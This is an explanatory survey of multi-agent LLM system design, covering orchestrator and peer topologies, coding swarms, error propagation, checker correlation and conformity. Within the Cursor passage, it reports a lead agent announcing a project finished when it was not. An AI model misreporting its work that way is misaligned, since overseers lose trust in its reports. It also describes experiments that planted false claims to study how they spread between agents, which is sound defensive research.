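Information theory sets a limit on what any summary can keep. Let Y be the correct answer, X the evidence that a subagent reads, and Z the summary it writes from X. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures, in bits, how much X reduces uncertainty about Y. If Z depends on Y only through X, the data processing inequality says that

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

Rewriting the evidence can't add information about the answer. Suppose the two totals for engineering are equally likely before anyone opens the leavers table, leaving one bit of uncertainty. The table shows which total is right, so I(Y;X) is 1 bit. If the subagent would write "allowing for six departures" in either case, I(Y;Z) is 0, and the orchestrator can't work out which total is right from that sentence, however much it reasons.

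Subagents' reports can be accurate and still leave out the information needed to answer a question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a case in which one agent knows the type of connector a customer ordered and another knows the type the company delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Combining these reports gives no further information about whether the connectors match, but sharing the two types would settle the question. In a fuller version of this task, the best rule for combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave the right answer in all 60. An orchestrator that asks its subagents only for verdicts and confidence scores could run into the same problem.

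Tran and Kiela (2026) use the inequality to argue for single agents in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. An agent with the full context could always write the messages a team would have exchanged, then answer from them. The lowest achievable error rate is therefore never higher with the full context than with the messages.

But the argument applies to an ideal reader, which real models are not. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted text. In principle it contains the same information as the plain version, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other, but a person can use only the plain one. Processing can therefore increase *usable* information even though it can't increase mutual information. A subagent that reduces forty files to one relevant function may do something similar.

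Experiments support this. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), small models summarised long documents for larger models, which then answered questions about them. On a set of patient records, systems with summarisers of 7 to 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o working alone by 4 percentage points. On financial filings, they reached only 97% of its accuracy. Of the faulty summaries, 36.3% contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer, and 30.4% left out necessary details. On the patient records, enlarging the summariser from about 1 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the model that read the summaries from 70 to 405 billion raised it by only 12%. These models are old now, but this last result may still be useful to designers, because it suggests that using a weak subagent with a strong orchestrator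 to save money could be a mistake.

Chu and Shen found a case where a complete message was worse than a short one. One agent had an error code and another had a table of 1,024 entries. When the final model received the whole table in a compact code, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. When the first agent instead sent its error code to the second and got back the one relevant entry, the final model answered all 25. It also answered all 25 from the full table when Chu and Shen gave it eight times as much room to reason. The full table therefore contained the necessary information, but extracting it took more computation than the model originally had.

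### One agent or several on the same budget

Several agents usually do more reasoning than one, so a fair comparison must hold the total amount of reasoning fixed. Tran and Kiela did this with four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families, on questions that required several facts. Each team had to share the same allowance of thinking tokens that a single agent received. Thinking tokens are those a model produces while reasoning, before its answer. In the sequential design, a planner split the question into steps, agents worked through them in order, and a final agent combined the results. In the debate design, two agents answered, criticised each other, and passed their work to a final agent. The table shows average accuracy.

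| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams beat the single agent only when the token limit was too low for useful reasoning. With 10,000 tokens, debate nearly caught up with the single agent, but the sequential team, the design closest to an orchestrator with subagents, stayed about four points behind.

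The researchers also damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received, to see whether this would favour the team. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic did not put the team ahead, so a cluttered context alone may not justify using one.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reached a similar conclusion from nine published studies. On average, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points below single models that could make several attempts or had a matched budget. In one of the studies, five agents were right 71.5% of the time after debating, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers, taken before the debate, was right 74.7% of the time.

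These results are a good reason to doubt that discussion by itself improves reasoning, but they are less informative about a subagent that searches a codebase or a payroll database. Tran and Kiela gave all their agents the same question and no tools. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages can't add information when every agent already has the same evidence. The case for using several agents is stronger when each has information the others lack and passes it on.

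### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Psychologists test this in people with a task called a hidden profile. Each group member gets a set of shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and some private facts. The right option becomes clear only when the group combines the private facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of such studies, which found that groups discussed shared information much more than private information and often missed the right option.

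*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents choose between three destinations. All four are told that West City has well-supplied hotels and a bridge leading to it. Only one agent is told that the river's surface is just below the bridge, and only one other is told that a dam upstream is about to release water. Other private facts count against the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill.

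Across 15 models, groups with divided evidence were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best groups, made up of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, reached 67.1%.

The researchers changed how they let agents communicate on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents had failed to share information, to ask for it or to combine it.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
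| :- | :- | :- |
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent disclosed all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts almost perfectly once everyone had them. Groups failed mainly because agents didn't volunteer facts or ask for them. Weaker groups agreed on an answer before the private facts came out, while the best models pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked what else was missing. Telling agents to share everything helped, but GPT-4.1 groups still scored only 46.7% on three tasks, compared with 73.3% for one agent with all the facts. Larger groups also tended to do worse. Groups of three averaged 51.4% and groups of seven averaged 2.3%, although on different tasks.

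The structured exchange had two rounds, in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and voted. An orchestrator could ask its subagents for the same things.

All the models tested in HiddenBench are now out of date, but later work suggests the problem persists. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents with divided data found suitable ways to communicate but still failed to reach correct answers. That looks more like a failure to combine information than a failure to share it, so the diagnosis from HiddenBench may not hold for tasks that require computation as well as disclosure.

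Even after agents share the facts, someone has to choose which ones to keep. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that keeps only the first fact is true but could still lead to the wrong choice. Keeping the most relevant facts didn't reliably prevent this, because misleading facts can be relevant too. Keeping the rarest facts was no better on average than choosing at random. Accuracy depended on whether the facts that were kept favoured the right option.

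Imel and colleagues also found that models gave extra weight to a fact when its label showed that many agents held it, even though the researchers had given it to all of them. Removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points in the standard hidden-profile arrangement. If an orchestrator gives three subagents last quarter's total and all three mention it in their reports, the orchestrator still has only one source for that figure.

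An orchestrator can at least ask questions before its subagents report. In a smaller version of Chu and Shen's error-code task, with messages limited to 64 tokens, sending the code first led to 100 correct answers out of 100, while sending as much of the table as would fit led to 74. But a small Gemma model left the code out of its request in 32 of 50 exchanges and gained nothing from asking. In the staffing example, the orchestrator should ask "Which entries in the leavers table would change this total?" in the original task description, because it will have little reason to ask later if it sees only "allowing for six departures".

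## Should subagents take orders or work as peers?

So far, the payroll and research subagents have reported only to the orchestrator. A designer could instead let them message each other, argue about the wage forecast and agree on the budget without it. This is a choice of topology, or who may send messages to whom. It also affects autonomy, because agents with no orchestrator must choose their own tasks.

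### Four arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team.

Independent workers each do the whole task without communicating, and the program joins their outputs. For example, three independent workers would each write a staffing budget, and the finance team would get all three in one document.

Workers under an orchestrator exchange messages only with it, as in the staffing example. The orchestrator checks their reports and may assign more work.

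Subagents that debate as peers have no orchestrator. Each sends its answer to all the others, reads theirs and revises its own. After a few rounds, they settle on a common answer.

A mixed design keeps the orchestrator but lets workers send some messages to each other. For example, the payroll subagent could ask the research subagent directly whether its wage forecast includes bonuses.

### What the scaling study found

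The 2026 revision of the study covers six task sets and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was retired before it could be tested on the last two sets, which left 260 combinations of task set, model and arrangement. Every team had three workers, and all the systems used the same tools and prompts. The table shows how far each kind of team scored above or below a single agent on four of the six sets.

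| Tasks | Single agent's score | Independent | Orchestrator | Debate | Mixture |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

The changes are relative, so a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis means orchestrated teams scored 63.1% instead of 34.9%. On web research, debate raised the score by 9.2%, an orchestrator made almost no difference, and independent workers scored 35% lower. On command-line tasks, independent workers scored 1.7% higher and orchestrated teams scored 19.2% lower. Across all six sets, using a team lowered scores by an average of 0.3%.

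The agents' records suggest why the effects differ so much. A single agent crafting a diorite wall in Minecraft took three turns to look up the recipe, put the diorite in place and craft the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took only one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two subagents had little to do. On financial questions, separate subagents could study regulatory news, company filings and the effects on operations without waiting for one another's results.

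However, the comparison may have favoured the teams. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the systems' budgets at an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their settings allowed a single agent 10 steps and an orchestrated team up to 45 (three subagents, five rounds, three steps per round). Some of the gain on financial analysis could therefore come from extra searching. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) similarly objects that research on multi-agent systems rarely counts all the tokens the orchestrator uses. It argues that fixing the total budget removes most of the disagreement about whether teams help, leaving the question of when splitting the work is worthwhile.

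### Overheads and errors

Kim and colleagues also measured how much coordination each arrangement needed. The overhead in this table is the number of extra turns compared with a single agent, which averaged 7.2 turns and succeeded 46.6% of the time.

| Measure | Independent | Orchestrator | Debate | Mixture |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Average turns | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 58% | 285% | 263% | 515% |
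| Average success | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Trace-level error factor | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

The trace-level error factor uses the tokens in the agents' records to estimate how much extra work arises when coordination fails. A factor of 17 for independent workers does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible when a single agent already fails more than half the time.

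The task-level measure is closer to what most readers would expect. It divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

A = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single),

where P is the share of tasks completed successfully. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give 1.18 for independent workers and within 0.03 of 1 for the other arrangements. The trace-level factor also had no significant effect of its own on success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination, so it is poor evidence that an orchestrator makes answers four times as reliable as independent work.

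An orchestrator seemed to prevent some mistakes. Single agents left out a fact they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for orchestrated teams and 24.1% for independent workers. More communication also created new problems, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 1.8% of cases under an orchestrator and 12.4% in the mixture.

Independent workers might do better if the program compared their outputs instead of just joining them. In the study described earlier, a majority vote on separate answers did better than debate.

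### Can a designer predict when a team will help?

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their results to predict how well each system would do. It explained about 37% of the variation in results they had held back. A simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The equation was better at ranking the arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases from the same sets of tasks. But when the researchers tested three newer models on web research, the equation predicted that the mixture would be best for all three, and the mixture was not the best arrangement for any of them.

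The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In the fitted equation, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%.

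The rule makes sense in principle, since a team has less room to improve on an agent that already does well. But the threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the tendency of results from the same set of tasks to resemble each other.

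They tested the rule on 16 combinations of model and task set, and in 15 it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, so a typical score was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The study's main models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also out of date. Kim and Liu (2026) summarised an earlier version of the study for Google Research in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. That version had only 180 combinations, and one of its stronger patterns, that overhead did more harm on tasks with many tools, lost statistical significance when the researchers added 80 more.

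*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. In each team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database subagent made all the tool calls, and an adviser checked company policy. A team could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent typically did. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that met the researchers' basic checks, and about equally well in the other.

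The rule predicted that teams would help in two of these combinations, where single agents succeeded only 32.7% and 34.0% of the time. The teams' success rates were lower, at 19.3% and 12.0%. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, a team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

A serious flaw in these teams' design, though, was that the orchestrator wrote detailed orders for database changes without seeing descriptions of the tools that would make them. Only 25% of its orders ran as written, and 13% named a tool that didn't exist. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised the share that ran as written to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the full experiment with this change. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against orchestrators that give precise orders without knowing the tools than against orchestrators in general.

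### Many advisers and one writer

Cognition ran into the same problem with its programming agents. Its general rule, as Yan puts it, is that multi-agent systems work best when "writes stay single-threaded". Any number of agents may search, review or advise, but only one makes changes.

The rule follows from the earlier point that actions carry implicit decisions. Two subagents can read the salary database at the same time without interfering with each other, but if both edit the budget, their decisions may conflict. An adviser's mistake does less damage because the writer can reject the advice. Yan notes that most subagents in use are read-only for this reason and resemble tools more than collaborators.

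For larger pieces of work, such as a product feature that needs ten separate code changes or a migration that affects a dozen services, Cognition lets a manager agent divide up the work and start child agents to carry out the parts. The child agents write code too, so at this scale the rule seems to become one writer for each part.

Cognition also found that subagents didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to other subagents. Suppose the payroll subagent learns that the company has moved its annual pay rise from January to April. The research subagent could be looking for wage forecasts for the wrong months, but the payroll subagent was asked only for a salary total, so it has no reason to mention the change. Yan attributes this to models not having been trained in settings where they needed to send such messages. Cognition had to work separately on this problem, the over-prescriptive orders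 and the false assumption of shared knowledge, and Yan says it is still improving on all three.

Yan nevertheless prefers managers to large networks of agents that negotiate with each other, which he calls "mostly a distraction". Cognition published no measurements of its manager system, so this is an experienced developer's judgement based on one product.

### Hundreds of agents writing code

In several 2026 projects, dozens or hundreds of agents wrote one program together, which seems to contradict the single-writer rule. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, another maker of programming tools, first gave its agents equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

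Agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents got only as much done as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents still preferred small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts of the project.

Cursor then tried giving the agents different roles. One version had a single lead agent that planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this agent had too many jobs. It sometimes stopped launching workers, did the work itself or announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

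In the design Cursor settled on, planners divide the project into tasks and can hand whole areas to sub-planners, but they write no code. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner a report that includes any concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the plan. A discovery can then reach an agent with a wider view of the project, which didn't happen by default at Cognition.

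Hundreds of agents used a system like this to write a web browser with over a million lines of code in about a week. Cursor had to relax its checks along the way. It removed an agent that inspected and merged every agent's work because that agent had become a bottleneck. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the project badly, because many agents tried to fix the same small mistake and got in each other's way. Cursor accepted a small, steady number of errors and recommends a final clean-up before release.

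Carlini had more success with agents of equal status in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, for just under $20,000, without an orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file named after it. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.

Carlini's locks covered one task each, which may partly explain why they worked better than Cursor's. The compiler also had a large set of tests. Each failing test was a separate task, so the tests did much of what an orchestrator would otherwise do.

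This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which was effectively one enormous test. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved the problem by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. The agents then hit different bugs and could work in parallel again.

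The finished compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. But it relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on some machines, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Yan's related objection is that such demonstrations have a simple measure of success, which most real software lacks.

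### One owner for each decision

Lin concedes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser fell far short of polished software. The article also has the best evidence on how to keep many writers from conflicting. Cursor gave its old and new systems the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked them to rebuild it without access to the original code or the internet. A hidden test suite measured the results.

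| Runs with the model Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Running time measured | Under 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Conflicting changes | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main components | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. All versions of the new system eventually passed every test.

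Several changes probably contributed. In the old system, two planners could unknowingly design the same component in different ways. In the new one, planners have to make the design decisions themselves and ensure that each question is decided in only one branch of the project. They record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision links to it. When two agents change the same lines, a third agent with no stake in either version combines them. When workers did this themselves, they usually overwrote the other change or gave up their own.

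These changes suggest a way to reconcile Cursor's results with Yan's rule. Many agents can write at once if each design decision has a single owner and the other agents can find out what the owner decided. For a small job, the simplest way to do this is to have one agent do all the writing.

The new system also lets agents revisit bad decisions. Models often avoid changing a project's central code, even when it needs to change. Cursor lets a worker break something outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Other parts of the program then fail to compile, and the agents responsible for them find the comment and adapt their own code. Workers therefore have more autonomy than tool-style subagents, but other agents are bound to notice the changes they make this way.

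A strong planner also made it possible to use cheap workers. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the project cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the workers, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern in web research, where strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did slightly better than weak subagents under a strong one. The gap was only 2 to 5 percentage points on 100 questions, but there may be a real difference between the tasks. Cursor's planners had made most of the difficult decisions before a worker started, whereas a web researcher has to judge which pages are reliable.

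The SQLite experiment compared two multi-agent systems, so it doesn't show that either would beat a single agent on the same budget. The task was also unusually favourable, because it had a detailed specification and millions of database queries with known correct answers. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* mentions another project of this kind, in which 64 copies of a Claude model wrote over a million lines of code in 11 days to translate the software project Bun into another programming language. Most agents in commercial use do far less on their own. The same article cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of such agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

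### Matching the arrangement to the task

The best arrangement depends mostly on whether each step needs the result of the one before. If it does, as in the Minecraft tasks, extra agents mostly add messages, and a single agent is usually better. If the parts are separate, as in the financial questions, an orchestrator can assign them to different subagents and combine the results. Independent workers are enough when the parts don't need to fit together or when the program can choose an answer by vote.

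Peer agents need a result they can check for themselves. Carlini's agents could manage without an orchestrator because the tests showed what remained and whether a change had worked. Cursor's agents had a much vaguer goal, and they avoided the difficult parts until someone was responsible for them.

Agents that share files need more central control because they can make incompatible changes to the same thing. A single writer is the safest choice for a short document. A large program can have many writers, but it needs planners to divide the decisions and some way to merge conflicting changes.

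Debate is most useful when agents have different information and one agent's finding could change what another should look for, which may be why it did best on web research. But debate can also spread a false claim to every agent. It is harder to find a use for the mixture. It took the most turns and never came first on the financial, office or web tasks, where at least one kind of team beat a single agent.

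The staffing budget needs more than one of these arrangements. The payroll and research subagents can work separately, as long as the orchestrator tells both which months and departments to cover and asks each to report anything that might affect the other's work. One agent should then write the budget, because the headcount, the pay rise and the explanation depend on each other. A reviewer can recalculate the totals and suggest corrections, but the writer should make them. The email subagent should start only when the text is final, and it needs to exchange messages only with the orchestrator.

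## How does one agent's mistake spread, and what stops it?

Suppose the staffing budget has five subtasks, and a subagent gets each one wrong 5% of the time. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so about 23% of budgets contain at least one error. A checker that catches 80% of errors reduces the chance of an uncaught error to 1% per subtask, and the share of budgets with an error to about 5%.

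The second calculation assumes that the checker's misses are unrelated to the causes of the worker's errors, which is often false. In the earlier example, the payroll subagent counted two engineers as leavers although the personnel department had not confirmed they were leaving. A reviewer that gets the same list of six departures, without the note about unconfirmed ones, will calculate the same total and approve it.

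### When the checker shares the mistake

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula for this. Let p be the chance that the worker makes an error, q the chance that the checker would approve a wrong answer, and ρ the correlation between the two. The chance that an error gets through is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With p at 5% and q at 20%, five subtasks give these results:

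| Correlation | Share of the worker's errors that the checker misses | Budgets with at least one surviving error |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 17% |
| 0.46 | 100% | 23% |

A correlation of 0.3 removes about two-thirds of the checker's benefit. The correlation can't exceed 0.46 here, because at that point the checker misses every error the worker makes.

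Banu cites Knight and Leveson's finding that independently developed versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance, but doesn't estimate the correlation for language models. Models seem to have a similar problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models as checkers and found that models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families, and checks across families had the most potential benefit. Using a larger checker is a less reliable way to improve checking. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), how easily a checker detects an error depends partly on the model that made it, and larger checkers sometimes add nothing, for example when the worker is already strong.

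A check that doesn't use a language model, such as a script that adds up the salaries again, has different weaknesses from the worker's, but it will repeat the payroll subagent's mistake if it reads the same six names from the same column. Checking the budget requires different evidence, which in this case means asking the personnel department who is leaving.

### How an error passes between agents

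The arithmetic so far treats each error as staying in its own subtask. In a real system, other agents read the faulty report and build on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this as a kind of contagion. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a false claim in round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

Here β is the chance that a message from an agent relying on the claim persuades its reader, δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, and the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. If β is 30% and three neighbours all repeat the claim, the agent resists all three with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, so it adopts the claim with probability of about 66%, compared with 30% for a single neighbour.

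In the model, each repetition of a claim is a new chance to persuade an agent. This probably overstates the risk when the agent has a good reason to reject the claim, since that reason should still apply when a third neighbour repeats it.

The model also implies that a small error grows only if βλ is greater than δ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording who reads whom. λ is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for an orchestrator with four subagents. If β is 30%, an error under an orchestrator fades only if agents drop it at least 60% of the time each round, and no recovery rate is high enough when everyone reads everyone. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, and it fails for a one-way chain of agents. λ is zero there, so an error should never grow, but in the experiments errors travelled down whole chains.

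To fit the model, they planted a meaningless codeword in groups of five agents and counted how many repeated it. The estimated β was 0.92 in a chain, 0.67 with an orchestrator and 0.37 when all the agents read each other. Even at 0.37, four neighbours together give an agent an 84% chance of adopting the codeword, and it reached 98% of agents in that last group by the end. Agents almost never dropped it. This experiment measured copying, though, and an agent can copy a codeword without basing any decision on it.

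The main experiment used a more realistic error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers tested six popular agent-building frameworks, with three or four agents in each system, and put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks, the error reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89% of agents on average. Reviewer agents did not reliably stop it.

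Agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions, so the experiment resembles an orchestrator giving a mistaken briefing more than a subagent returning a wrong number. When the researchers put a plain false claim in an ordinary message instead, it rarely reached the final result. The main exception was a set of maths problems in the framework MetaGPT, where the claim reached the final result in 46.7% of runs.

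### Mistakes that start at the top

Xie and colleagues also varied where the error began in the two frameworks that use an orchestrator. An error that started with the orchestrator reached 100% of agents in both, while one that started with a subagent reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. An orchestrator can evidently contain many of its subagents' errors, but no agent does the same for the orchestrator. This containment fits Kim and colleagues' finding that orchestrated teams did less extra work because of errors than independent teams did.

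*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference with three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. The agents answered questions that required facts from several documents. A factual error in the input that agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error lowered accuracy from 38% to 8% in a group where all the agents communicated with each other.

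If the orchestrator mistakenly writes "six engineers are leaving" in every task description, the payroll subagent, the writer and the reviewer may all agree on the wrong total.

Studies of ordinary failures also suggest that the setup deserves a lot of attention. The usual starting point is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They derived 14 types of failure from 150 records of agents' work, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). Their human annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full dataset has 1,642 records from seven frameworks, but *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled them.

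The table compares the shares from an early version of MAST, as given in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), with a later count from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the same categories to its own agents' runs.

| Type of failure | MAST, 2025 | *Think Locally, Explain Globally* |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Design of the system, including vague tasks and roles | 41.8% | 44.2% |
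| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Missing or faulty checks | 21.3% | 23.5% |

The similarity is encouraging, although the second column covers only one system. In 9.1% of that system's failures, a check approved a wrong output, and in 6.8%, an agent went ahead when it should have asked for clarification. These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a system fails. They also don't establish causes, since a vague task description and a careless reviewer can both contribute to the same wrong budget.

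A newer classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows one failure to have several labels for this reason. But it is based only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and agents may ignore or misread each other just as often in discussions that reach the right answer.

### Giving up a right answer

An agent can also start with the right answer and abandon it after reading the other agents' views. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which peer criticism eliminated a correct minority view. A correct majority can be overturned too. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents discussed a question about spider behaviour. Four began with the right answer, and all seven were only 55% to 63% confident. After three rounds in which every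 agent read all the others' messages, the group had settled on the wrong answer, with confidence as high as 80%.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured this effect in 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered a question alone. If the model was right, the researchers asked again and added that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice), GPQA (difficult science, multiple choice) and SimpleQA (short factual questions with no options). The table shows how often models switched from the right answer to that wrong one.

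| What the model was shown | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who expressed certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who each gave a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, so the model had little basis for keeping them when peers disagreed. Answers it kept after seeing one peer's wrong answer were more likely to reflect real knowledge, but four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

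Among these models of 14 to 70 billion parameters, size didn't predict which ones abandoned correct answers. Models were most vulnerable when they couldn't check the answer themselves. On SimpleQA, they abandoned 77.5% of correct numbers, compared with 59.8% of correct names of people. This suggests a risk for a budget, where most of the claims are numbers that an agent can't verify without opening the database.

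Agents can be instructed to keep their answers when peers disagree, but they may then ignore peers who are right as well as those who are wrong. Hussain and Nielbo therefore also measured how often models corrected a wrong answer when their peers were right. With the strongest existing method, which asks a model to reflect before it commits, models kept 7.9 more right answers per hundred on MMLU but made 15.3 fewer corrections per hundred. The two figures come from different questions, so they can't be combined into a net loss. All five methods that asked for an immediate answer had the same kind of tradeoff.

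Reasoning step by step before answering was the only method that improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and it did so only in MMLU subjects where models could work out the answer themselves. On GPQA and SimpleQA it had the same trade-off as the other methods. This makes sense because an instruction can make a model more or less likely to change its answer, but the model needs new evidence to tell good advice from bad.

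Experiments suggest agents also respond to irrelevant facts about who is speaking. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels. When the researchers divided the participants into a meaningless "Group Blue" and "Group Green", models adopted the answer 16.4% of the time if the peers were in their own group and 4.2% if they were in the other. When models reasoned before answering, the unlabelled rate fell to 6.7% and most of the effect of group labels disappeared. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that authority labels made models more likely to choose an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

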